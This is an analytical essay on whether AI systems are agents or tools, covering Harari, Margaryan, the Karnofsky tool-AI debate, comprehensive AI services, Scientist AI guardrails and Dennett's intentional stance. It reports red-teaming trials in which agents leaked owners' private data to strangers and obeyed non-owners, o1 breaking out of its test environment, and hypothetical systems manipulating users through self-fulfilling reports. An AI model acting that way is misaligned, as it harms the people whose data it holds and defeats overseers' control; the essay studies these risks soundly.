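# Agent or tool: who counts as the actor in AI risk

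## Four answers to the question of who acts

Writers on AI risk disagree about who or what does the harm when an AI system is involved. Their answers include the person who used the system, the person and the machine together, the company or state behind them, and the AI system itself. The choice affects whether people focus on criminals, corporate incentives or the inner workings of the software, for example. Public debate usually reduces the question to whether AI is an agent or a tool. The historian Yuval Noah Harari tells audiences that it is an agent and not a tool. Anoush Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, replied that it is a tool.

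Harari has made the claim for some years, using different examples. Talking to Nathan Gardels in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he contrasted AI with the printing press and the atom bomb, since people decided what to print and which cities to bomb. At Davos in January 2026, he said that a person decides whether a knife cuts salad or kills someone, but that AI is a knife that "can decide by itself", according to the transcript that accompanies Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). In London in October 2026, he made the same point using nuclear energy as the example, according to The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026).

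Harari (2025) gave his most explicit test in Beijing in March 2025, in *AI and the Paradox of Trust*. A machine must learn and change, make decisions and invent new ideas, all by itself. A coffee machine that automatically makes an espresso when someone presses a button fails. One that has monitored a customer for weeks, predicts the order and brews it before anyone presses a button has learned and made a decision. If it also invents a drink and offers it the next day, it meets all three requirements.

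Harari illustrates the danger with an old, partly mythical story about the Anglo-Saxon conquest of Britain. The king of the Britons hires Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his northern enemies. They win, notice that the king is weak and his country rich, and take the country. Harari argued at Davos that rulers understand this danger with human mercenaries but don't see it with the AI they plan to bring into their wars.

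Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, was responding to a similar line from Harari on *The Daily Show*. She sorts talk about AI into three framings. In one, AI is a competitor that displaces people, and she places Harari there. In another, AI is a collaborator that shares a "conjoined agency" with people, which she thinks wrongly puts persons and artefacts on the same footing. She defends the third, in which a person uses AI to reach an outcome that the person has chosen. She defines an agent as something that acts with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness (roughly, regulating one's own conduct) and self-reflexivity (examining one's own thoughts and actions), and she argues that current machines have none of these. She also cites the philosopher Thomas Fuchs to argue that talk that seems to transfer agency to machines really transfers it to the people who design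 and control them.

The dispute is partly over a definition. The coffee machine that invents a drink passes Harari's test, but it fails Margaryan's because nothing in the story suggests that it examines its own thoughts. They could agree on every fact about the machine and still disagree about what to call it. The dispute is also partly about what people ought to do. Margaryan's tool framing includes the recommendation that AI stay firmly under human control, which no discovery about present software could refute. Harari wants human control too, and told The Nerve's audience that people still have it but could lose it quickly. He could be right that the word "tool" makes leaders careless, and she could also be right that the word "agent" lets designers escape notice.

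For most purposes a loose definition covers the common ground. An agent is a system whose behaviour aims at goals, and how much more it needs depends on the test in use. A tool serves a purpose that its user sets, and adds no goals of its own. (The same two words also name two ways of designing an AI system, a contrast that Holden Karnofsky drew in 2012.)

### From model to AI agent

The software industry uses "AI agent" for products that connect a model to software that lets it take many steps with little supervision. A product can be called an agent without passing either Harari's test or Margaryan's.

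A model is a trained network, stored as a very large set of fixed numbers called weights. By itself, a language model only takes in text and computes a continuation. Each copy running on one task or conversation is an instance, and a company can run thousands of instances from the same weights at once.

Next, someone connects the model to software that gives it a text listing the available commands, such as reading an inbox or sending a message. When the model's output contains a command, the software carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. After a few dozen rounds, a network that only continues text has searched a mailbox, drafted a reply and sent it.

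Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe the remaining parts in detail in *Agents of Chaos*. They set up six AI agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program, gave them e-mail accounts and a chat server, and had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break them. Each agent's instructions, consisting of a persona, operating rules and notes about the owner, were stored in ordinary text files that OpenClaw inserted into the model's input at every turn. Memory worked much the same way, through a long-term file and daily logs. Permissions determined what the agents' commands could reach. An owner can grant read-only access to a single calendar, but these agents had unrestricted use of their machines' command line. A timer started each agent every thirty minutes to work through a checklist, so in principle it could act without a new request.

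Harari's test gives a less clear result when the model and the system around it are considered separately. "Learn and change by itself" is hardly true of a model whose weights stay fixed while it runs, but it is true to a modest degree of the whole system, because these agents could rewrite their own memory and instructions. As for deciding, humans initiated most of what the agents did, and even an agent told to act autonomously tended to come back for detailed instructions. That finding reflects buggy timers and the models of early 2026, though, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the second Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, report that agents have been growing more autonomous as well as more numerous. They see the important difference from earlier generative AI as agents' ability to act, which lets them directly affect the systems they connect to.

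Such a system has a developer, who builds the model or the product, a deployer, who connects it to real systems, and a user, who gives it a request. One firm can be all three. Shapira and colleagues instead distinguish the provider, who supplies the model, the owner, who sets up the agent and can revoke its permissions, and the non-owner, who is anyone else who interacts with it. They need the last role because an agent with an e-mail address receives requests from people it owes nothing to. Bengio and colleagues add cloud platforms and open-source projects to the parties that manage the risks, and conclude that no party can make AI agents reliable and secure alone.

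### One leaked file, four actors

Suppose a small furniture shop lets an AI agent handle its e-mail. A clerk tells the agent to clear the inbox, which includes a message from a stranger asking for the file on a customer's order. The agent finds the file, which contains the customer's home address and bank details, and sends it to the stranger. Nobody at the shop reads the reply before it goes out.

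The shop is invented, but the failure is realistic. In one of the trials by Shapira and colleagues, an assistant in charge of a mailbox refused a direct request for its owner's social security number, then disclosed the same number, along with bank and medical details, inside a complete e-mail. The person who received it had no authority over the mailbox. (The owner was fictional and the researchers had planted the data.)

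One answer is that a person, the stranger, leaked the customer's file, using the assistant to get it as a burglar uses a crowbar to get into a house. This explains why anyone was after the file.

Another answer is the clerk and the assistant together, since they jointly handle the shop's mail. This explains how the file could go out unread, if the clerk had stopped checking the assistant's replies after months of correct ones.

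The actor could also be an institution, either the shop that opened its customer records to save on wages or the company that sold the same assistant to a thousand other shops. This explains why having a different clerk on duty that morning would probably have made no difference.

The last answer is the AI system. This answer explains why this particular message got bank details in reply, which is the one step that no person chose.

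The four answers differ in their unit of analysis, the thing whose behaviour they are meant to explain. "Actor" here means only whatever an answer identifies as the doer, so calling the assistant the actor does not imply that it passes any test of agency. The four answers can all be true of the same events, and they compete only when somebody insists on a single culprit or cause.

Margaryan's three framings correspond to three of the four answers. If AI is a tool, the person acts; if it is a collaborator, the pair acts; if it is a competitor, the AI system acts. None of her framings makes the institution the actor, though her remark about those who design and control the machines brings it in indirectly. Harari gives institutions an even smaller role. In the Digital Watch transcript, he calls the legal personhood of corporations a fiction, because executives, shareholders or trustees really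 make the decision when a company like Alphabet buys another. He argues that AI systems will soon be able to run a corporation with no such people inside. Both sides of the public dispute mostly pass over the question of whether companies and states act in some sense of their own.

### Prediction, prevention and responsibility

"Who acted?" combines three questions: which description best predicts what will happen next, where someone can best prevent the harm, and who should be held responsible for it. In the furniture shop case, each question has a different answer.

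The shopkeeper wants to predict what the assistant will do with the next message of this kind. Knowing the clerk's character helps little. It helps more to know that the assistant tends to satisfy whoever is writing to it. Shapira and colleagues saw this pattern in several of their cases, where agents went along with whoever spoke most urgently, most recently or most coercively. This describes the AI system as though it had an aim. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a thing's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. The stance is justified here if its predictions are accurate, whatever is or isn't happening inside the machine.

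The deployer, here the shop, is best placed to prevent such a leak, even though the best forecast came from describing the assistant. A better model might leak less, but the shop cannot retrain the model. A language model also receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so it has no dependable way to tell an order from its owner apart from an order inside a stranger's e-mail. Shapira and colleagues regard this weakness as structural, not as a fixable bug. The shop can change the assistant's permissions much more easily. If the assistant could not open bank details, it could not send them, and requiring the clerk to approve every attachment would also have stopped this leak.

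Responsibility is harder to assign. If the stranger is a thief, much of the blame belongs to the thief. But the shop had a duty of care towards its customer, and the developer may have advertised the product as safe for exactly this work. Shapira and colleagues discuss a similar problem, in which an agent wrecked its owner's e-mail setup at the request of a non-owner. They list the possible culprits as the person who asked, the agent, the owner who configured no access controls, the programmers who gave the agent unrestricted command-line access, and the provider whose training left the model open to this kind of pressure. They do not choose among them, because they think the answer depends on the discipline. Psychology studies how people actually assign blame, philosophy how they should, and law how disputes are settled in practice.

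Their own vocabulary shows that the questions can be answered separately. They write that an agent "believed" or "refused" something where that is the shortest description of its behaviour, but they disclaim any view about inner experience or moral agency and keep the word "responsibility" for people and institutions. Dog owners make similar distinctions. They predict what the dog will do from what it wants, use a gate to prevent bites, and pay for the damage when it bites someone. Nobody thinks the dog's desire to bite excuses the owner. Likewise, calling the shop's assistant an agent in order to forecast its behaviour need not excuse anyone.

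This answers only part of Margaryan's worry. A company can still say "the AI did it" and hope the public accepts this as an excuse. Separating the questions also doesn't guarantee that the one about responsibility has a good answer. Shapira and colleagues warn that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, the result can be something for which no single human can reasonably claim responsibility. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame. Where such a gap exists, calling the machine a tool would not close it, because the gap comes from how people have spread knowledge and control among themselves and their machines.

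Three terms common in writing about AI risk also differ in who they treat as the actor. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally uses AI to cause, as when the stranger is a fraudster. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues something its developers or users did not want. For example, training might have left the assistant disposed to please every correspondent, at the customer's expense. Structural risk is harm that arises from interactions among many parties, none of whom intends it or is clearly at fault. For example, every furniture shop in the country might have cut its staff and opened its records because its rivals had.

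In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) draw similar lines by asking which actor, if any, has bad intent. Their "misalignment" is narrower, because the system must cause the harm knowingly. They put harm that a system causes unknowingly in a separate category, mistakes. Classifying the shop's leak under their scheme therefore requires deciding what the assistant knew, so the question of agency affects which safeguards a developer chooses.

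Solving one of these problems also does not solve the others. An assistant that does exactly what its user wants will help a user who is a thief. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, accept that misaligned AI of general, human-like ability could be catastrophic, and argue that an aligned version would bring a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse, although they see no reason in principle why every technique must.

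## Building AI as a tool or as an agent

Holden Karnofsky drew the contrast between tool and agent while co-directing GiveWell, which evaluates charities. He was deciding whether to recommend the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which worked on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to his summary in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), the institute argued that an AGI would have a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome, and would reshape the world to maximise that score. The institute believed almost any such rule would lead to disaster, so somebody had to work out a safe one first. Karnofsky objected that nobody had shown that an AGI had to work this way.

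Karnofsky described two designs that begin with the same calculation. Given a fixed set of data D, the program works out which action A would maximise some quantity P. An agent then carries out A. A tool instead shows a person what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions would also give a high P. Programmers can build either one if they can separate the calculation from the action, which Karnofsky thought was possible for nearly all modern software.

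His example was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program may misinterpret a request and rank a bad route first, but it has no reason to trick the driver, because it isn't programmed to get the car anywhere.

This test depends entirely on the last step. IBM's Watson was in "agent mode" when it competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have shown a person its top answers with a score for each, which would have made it a tool. Neither version examines its own thoughts, so both fail Margaryan's test.

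Karnofsky claimed that an AGI built as a tool would be extremely useful and far safer than one built as an agent. He also argued that this should be "our default picture" of how AGI would work, since practically all software already worked that way. But in an e-mail exchange, he and the programmer Jaan Tallinn agreed that a tool that worked like Google Maps for every kind of goal would be dangerous in the wrong hands (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). The design would reduce the risk of misalignment but not the risk of misuse.

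### Whether displaying a plan makes it safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that the word "display" leaves out most of what such a system would have to do. Google Maps deals with a known network of roads, and a driver can check its answer at a glance. A general planner could never examine every possible action, so it would need shortcuts to find promising ones. It would also need a model of the world, a grasp of what the user wants and a way to explain its choice. It might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure a cancer. If biologists cannot work out how the protein will fold, they have to trust the answer without checking it, and requiring their approval adds little protection.

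Attempts to fix this can make it worse. If programmers score the program on whether its reports turn out to be true, it can raise its score by writing reports that cause their own predictions to come true. In an example Yudkowsky took from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself in despair. His death makes the prediction true and ends the disease at no cost.

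In *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, one contributor objected that this program is still an agent. In a real tool, choosing the answer and choosing how to present it would be separate processes, so nothing would adjust the presentation to make the answer come true. But the contributor admitted that each such requirement makes it less likely that nearly all powerful AI systems will be tools. This weakens Karnofsky's case, which needed tools to be both safe and the normal outcome.

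Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, focused on the summary a program would give of its plan. The most effective plan for a large goal might be a long series of computer commands whose effects no reader could judge, so people would depend on the program's description. Defining a good description looks about as hard as defining a safe utility function. If "good" means that people will later agree with it, then a plan that rewires people's minds until they agree scores very well. People can't compare several summaries and pick the best, because they don't know what the summaries leave out.

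Armstrong added that a plan only works if people keep following it. A plan that opens with a list of murders would rank low, because people would stop after the first few. The ranking would favour plans that people never want to stop following. It would also favour plans that use the AI system itself, since it is its owner's most capable resource. *Tools want to become agents* (2014) builds its whole argument on this second point. The argument requires only that "put the program in charge" comes out near the top of an honest ranking, so the program doesn't have to want anything, despite the paper's title.

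These arguments are strong against a very capable planner whose workings nobody can inspect, but weaker where the score covers only the proposed action. If a program scores bridge designs by how well they would stand up if built, wording its report more persuasively would not raise a design's score. The engineer Eric Drexler (2019) argued more generally in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a system can estimate the results of an action without looking for ways to get the client to choose it. He added that competition might still favour systems whose messages are more appealing than they should be.

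Karnofsky had also assumed that people could see how a tool reached its conclusions. By 2016 he had largely abandoned this assumption. He wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that deep learning, which trains large networks on data, seemed to make such transparency extremely hard to achieve.

Tallinn had made a simpler objection in 2011. Karnofsky had described his tool as a short program that predicts and scores the outcome of each possible action, then reports the best action. Tallinn pointed out that anyone could add a "master" program that repeatedly runs the tool and carries out the action it reports. Karnofsky thought this was probably right, but he doubted that people would do it with a program like Google Maps. He wrote that connecting one's car to it was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", but engineers have since spent years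 building driverless cars. Tallinn's master program resembles the software that turns a language model into an AI agent. A safe tool can therefore become part of an unsafe agent without being modified.

### Why developers might prefer agents

Yudkowsky also disputed the prediction that tools would be the default. He argued that Karnofsky had looked at the software people notice, which mostly displays information. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without waiting for a person's approval. Programmers often leave out human approval because it isn't worth the delay.

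*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, makes an economic argument about the delay that human checks cause. If a human check takes a fraction h of the time needed for a decision, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times faster. A trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay can therefore become at most twice as fast.

The pressure to remove the person also grows as the machine improves. Suppose a program takes nine minutes to do a task and a person takes one minute to approve the result. Dropping the approval makes the process about 11% faster. If a newer program does the same work in 5.4 seconds, dropping the approval makes the process about twelve times as fast.

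People can also start to make the results worse. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human players mostly chose among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

This argument is convincing for chess and fast trading, where results come quickly and are easy to measure. It is less convincing for decisions such as whether a company should merge with a rival. Drexler argued that there is less reason to hand over control of strategic decisions, because speed matters less, more is at stake, and people can evaluate the advice. Gwern accepts that law, fear of rare disasters and the risk of hackers taking over a whole fleet of drones may slow or stop the spread of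 agents, but he claims that the pressure to build them will always be there.

Karnofsky had already heard a version of this argument, in which rival teams race to build agents to gain power. He replied that programmers reckless enough to release an AGI as an agent would probably also ignore any theory of how to do it safely, and that the sensible response would be security measures to stop people from launching such systems. This defends his policy advice quite well but doesn't support his prediction.

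Gwern also argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) learn to choose actions and can use the same ability to choose what to study. Suppose a learner has to find the point on a line where the correct label changes from "no" to "yes". With randomly chosen examples, it needs a number roughly proportional to 1/ε to reduce its error to ε. If it can get the label at the midpoint of the remaining stretch each time, the number is proportional to log(1/ε). For an error of one in a thousand, that is about ten examples instead of roughly a thousand.

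In harder tasks, a learner that cannot act may never see a success. Random movements of a robot arm almost never pick anything up, so a record of them contains little information about gripping. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first reached a professional level by learning to predict human moves, then surpassed every human player by playing against itself.

Gwern adds a short proof that agents can do at least as well as tools. An agent can always choose to just report, so it has every option that a tool has, and more. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also covers only performance, not safety, and a system that could act but has learned not to is less safe than one that cannot act.

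In the argument about learning, Gwern uses "action" broadly enough to include choosing the next training image or attending to one part of a sentence, as well as flying a drone. A system can do the first two and still only display its answers. So the argument shows that developers will train good tools with methods that also suit agents, but not that the finished product must act in the world. Early language models also became very capable just by predicting a fixed body of text, which was closer to what Karnofsky expected.

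Karnofsky nevertheless came closer to Gwern's view. In the 2016 document he wrote that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool, though he still saw some potential in tools. He had also once suspected that AI researchers ignored the institute because they privately held something like his tool argument. When Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the subject to their attention in 2014, he saw none of them make that argument.

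### General ability from many limited services

Drexler proposed a different way to get the benefits of AGI, which he called comprehensive AI services. He thought people had confused a general range of abilities with a single general mind. Customers want particular services, such as translating a contract or designing a spacecraft, and one of these services can be developing new ones. A customer describes a need, and development systems design, train and test a product for it, release it and improve it using feedback. The product itself does not have to redesign anything. Together the services could cover every task, although no single service does.

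Some of Drexler's services are agents in Karnofsky's sense, since they carry out actions. Drexler relies on limiting the task rather than on preventing the system from acting. A translation system might use superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but its training rewards only a good and efficient translation of the text in front of it. The task ends when the text does, and nothing about it gives the system a reason to gather resources or to stop people from switching it off.

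Many writers on AI risk had assumed that a large enough group of capable systems would behave as one agent with one utility function. They often cited a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Drexler replied that meeting these conditions can mean very little, since a program that acts only once meets them simply because it cannot be inconsistent. The theorem also covers only one agent at a time, and there is no standard way to add up the utilities of several. AI services can compete or criticise each other's proposals, and a customer can ask one to check another's work, which would be impossible if they were a single agent.

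The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, thought such services would probably arrive first but would not stay separate. He argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks also do not divide neatly. For example, to write his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how several services would share that work. Merging services would also be more efficient where many of them need the same abilities.

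Ngo expected the combination of AI services to become agent-like. Somebody has to choose which services to use for a new task and in what order. A service trained to do this for any task would need broad knowledge and would have to follow long-term plans. If it had a goal, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal. Ngo also imagined a chief executive who can no longer improve on one AI system's strategy or another's execution of it. The company would have no reason to keep the executive, and it might give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

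Drexler concedes in his report that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, that connected services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and that people will probably build AGI agents unless someone actively prevents it. His argument therefore shows only that a group of services need not become one agent.

Developers have since built systems that neither Ngo nor Drexler quite described. One language model can translate, write software and plan a holiday, so the merging Ngo expected has largely happened. But the model's weights are fixed after training, so learning stays separate from use, which is closer to Drexler's picture.

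### How the 2012 prediction turned out

The chat systems that became popular from late 2022 seemed to match Karnofsky's prediction. A person asked a question, the system answered, and the person decided what to do with the answer. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023), one contributor credited him with partly foreseeing this, but thought Gwern was winning the argument because people were turning the models into agents as fast as they could. Another pointed out that ChatGPT usually interpreted requests with common sense. Earlier writers had worried that an AI system told to fill a cauldron might flood the room to make sure the cauldron was full.

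Even then, chat systems only partly matched Karnofsky's description of a tool. His tool scores a set of actions and shows its calculation. A chat system continues a text, and neither its users nor its developers can see a list of the alternatives it evaluated. A person still decided what to do next, as with a tool, but the system lacked the transparency that was supposed to make tools safe.

By 2026, companies were also selling AI agents for long tasks such as software development, and the second Singapore Consensus reported that year a trend towards more agents with more autonomy. The 2012 prediction described the first popular products fairly well but failed to predict what developers would build next. Tallinn came closest to describing how the change would happen, and Gwern's economic argument explains much of why developers made it.

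*Aren't AIs just tools?* from If Anyone Builds It, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, agrees that AI companies build agents because customers want them. It also argues that developers could not reliably make docile tools if they tried, because training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The example shows a system taking steps nobody had asked for, but it is weaker evidence that o1 had added a goal of its own, because o1 took those steps to complete its assigned task.

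Most products fall between Karnofsky's two designs. An assistant may search a calendar freely but need approval to send an invitation. Asking which actions a system can take without approval is usually more informative than asking whether it is a tool or an agent.

### Limiting agency by design

Several recent proposals treat agency as something developers can leave out or reduce. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious of these proposals, a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Developers would train the system to explain what people say and do, not to imitate or please them. The training task would have a single best solution, so more computing power should bring the system closer to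 the correct probabilities and leave less room for hidden aims.

The plan also addresses self-fulfilling predictions. A forecast that a candidate will win may persuade people to vote for them, so a system that gained from being right could use its forecasts to change events. Bengio and colleagues would have the Scientist AI answer as if it did not exist or could not affect the world. This is a more careful version of the separation between answer and presentation that Karnofsky's defenders wanted.

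They expect people to use the Scientist AI for scientific research and to help build more capable AI safely. It could also act as a guardrail on AI agents. An agent would propose an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms, and the software would block the action if the risk exceeded a limit people had set. In the furniture shop, such a guardrail might have estimated the chance that the stranger had no right to the customer's file and stopped the e-mail.

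The main objection, from Tallinn, is that anyone with access to a very good predictor could repeatedly ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, then have another program carry out that action. The predictor would still have no goals, but the whole system would be an agent. Safety would therefore depend on who had access to the predictor and what they connected to it. The guardrail also needs a description of what counts as harm, and Bengio and colleagues themselves say it seems impossible to state the difference between right and wrong formally without listing every case. Gwern's economic argument also applies, since a company that checks every action may lose customers to one that doesn't.

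In 2025, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face made the narrower proposal that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, arguing that the risks to people grow as people hand over more control. Their scale of autonomy runs from programs whose output has no effect on what happens next to systems that write and run their own code. The proposal leaves room for useful agents with limited freedom, but the line is hard to draw. Ordinary programming assistants now write and run code, so a strict reading would ban popular products. A looser reading that bans only systems people cannot constrain would miss many harms, such as those caused by the shop's assistant, which needed only a mailbox and access to customer records.

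Another proposal from 2025 would regulate agency by degree, using three properties. Preference rigidity is how firmly a system sticks to its preferences under pressure, independent operation is how much it does without human input, and goal persistence is how long it keeps pursuing an aim. A regulator could allow more of each in a video game than in a power station. This suits the range of products on sale better than a choice between tool and agent, but regulators would need to measure the properties reliably, and the formal tests of agency this depends on are unsettled.

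Lower scores are also not always safer. A system with flexible preferences is easier for its owner to correct but also easier for a stranger to manipulate. The agents in the trials by Shapira and colleagues might have leaked less if they had held more firmly to their owners' instructions. A useful limit would have to distinguish resistance to the owner from resistance to everyone else.

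## Agency as a useful way to describe a system

Anyone who wants to regulate agency by degree needs a way to tell how much of it a system has. The best-known approach is to judge this by how an observer can best predict the system, regardless of what it is made of. Dennett (1971) explained the idea in *Intentional Systems* with a chess-playing computer.

A person playing chess against a computer could try to predict its next move in three ways. She could take the physical stance and trace the electrical energy through the machine until it prints a move. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables. She could take the design stance, assume that every part works as designed, and follow the program's instructions herself. By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to do this. Or she could take the intentional stance, assume that the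 computer has information about the board and aims at checkmate, and work out the most rational move. This may be her only practical method, though the prediction fails if the program plays badly.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" by treating it as having beliefs and desires. He was willing to include a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough, but he thought it a very poor example. The same mechanism could control the water level in a tank, and its "belief" would then be about water. If engineers gave it eyes, a knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it would fit fewer other roles, and we would have more reason to say that its beliefs were about the room it was in.

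Dennett's full claim has two parts. Treating a system as having beliefs and desires must predict its behaviour reliably, and it must give predictions that the other stances cannot give as easily. The second part answers the objection that the definition seems to admit everything, even a lectern, which behaves exactly as if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett replied that describing the lectern this way adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew it would do nothing.

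The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that Martians who could predict every particle in a human body would gain nothing from the intentional stance, so people would apparently not be believers from the Martians' point of view. Dennett answered that the Martians would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares with countless different finger movements and sounds, all of which affect the market in the same way. Dennett wrote that people are free to choose whether to adopt the stance, but that its success or failure is an objective fact.

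*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) defines a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the data, whether or not anyone has found that description. A grid of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits to list, but "ten black, ten white, repeated, with these exceptions" can be much shorter. Dennett also describes a chess computer that could in principle be built in the Game of Life, a grid on which one simple rule turns cells on and off. An observer who could see every cell could predict the computer perfectly from the rule, but only by calculating trillions of cells over many thousands of steps. An observer who saw that it was playing chess could instead predict its move by looking for a good one.

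### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. Their observer has two families of hypotheses. A device responds to its inputs according to a fixed rule. An agent has a goal and usually takes the action that best serves it. Each family assigns a probability to the behaviour the observer has seen, averaged over all its members. If the two start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

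P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D),

where G is the probability from the agent family and D the probability from the device family. Probability also corresponds to length, since behaviour with a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ takes about n bits to record. The family that wins is the one that compresses the behaviour more.

Suppose a cleaning robot makes eight moves through a maze, each in one of four directions. It meets four kinds of situation, always responds to each kind in the same way, and gets closer to its charger with every move. Describing it as a device requires a table with one response for each situation. Only one of the 4⁴ = 256 possible tables fits, so D = 1/256. To describe it as an agent, the observer considers four possible goals: the charger, the door, the window and the bin. Only the charger fits, so G = 1/4. The odds are 64 to 1 in favour of the agent description, a probability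 of about 98%. Measured in bits, it takes eight to pick the right table and two to pick the right goal. If the robot had circled a pillar instead, none of the four goals would have fitted, and the device description would have been favoured.

Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional mistakes, so one wrong move does not rule out a goal. They tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The triangle could be described as a device, responding only to the cell in front of it and its own last move, or as an agent heading for one of the balloons. The scores below measure how badly each type of description predicted the path. Each point of difference multiplies the odds in favour of the lower-scoring type by about 2.7.

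| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct path favours the agent by about 940 to 1, and the method attributes even the clumsy path to an agent. For the random path, it gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, but guessing that all four moves are equally likely would have scored 138.6, better than either family. The method is weak here because the observer has to choose between two families that both describe the path badly.

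Orseau and colleagues also applied the idea informally to real systems. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which proposes moves, clearly counts as an agent even when it runs without search, because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a mechanical description, which would be a huge list of weights. By this test, a system can be an agent without looking ahead or examining its own thoughts.

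### The objection that any behaviour fits some goal

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that every system with outputs can be seen as goal-directed. In its examples, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The paper also cites a classic result about inferring goals from behaviour. A reward function that gives zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

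McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, proved a stronger version. They interpret a system by assigning it a goal and beliefs about its environment, then check whether its behaviour gives it the best possible chance of success. Every system has at least one such interpretation. If its behaviour involves no randomness, it also has an interpretation under which no other behaviour would be as good. The observer can say the system believes it will have no chance of success if it ever does anything else. McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge for those who, like Orseau and colleagues, want to detect agents from their behaviour.

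The proof defeats any test that requires only that some goal fit, but it is less of a problem for a test that also counts the length of the goal. In the maze, "make exactly these eight moves" is one of 4⁸ = 65,536 possible goals of that kind, so it takes 16 bits to specify, twice as many as the device's table. Explaining the moves with the zero reward function also takes 16 bits, because it gives each move a probability of only one in four. The rock also fails this test because, as Orseau and colleagues point out, a desire to reach the ground does not explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. McGregor and colleagues suspect that their all-purpose interpretation would rarely if ever be useful, and admit that their framework does not yet provide a way to tell which interpretations are better.

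The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a similar condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sensations, and probably no single chemical mechanism covers all of these cases and no others. Saying that the animal wants food groups them under one description. A simple thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism every time, so attributing a goal to it groups no cases that the mechanism doesn't already cover.

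But simplicity does not always identify the right goal. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. Both explanations are simple and predict the losses. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations is therefore not enough to infer what an imperfectly rational agent wants.

Past predictive success may also be weak evidence about new situations. In a comment on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that arguments for catastrophic AI risk concern behaviour that nobody has yet observed. Even if the intentional stance has predicted a system well so far, someone still has to explain why it would keep doing so in circumstances where it predicts disaster. jbkjr replied that observers can demand a description that also holds in new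 circumstances, but agreed that finding one requires assumptions about how the system works inside. Shah's objection seems right. The stance can be used to define what calling a system an agent means, but forecasts of its behaviour in new circumstances need support from evidence about its training or mechanism.

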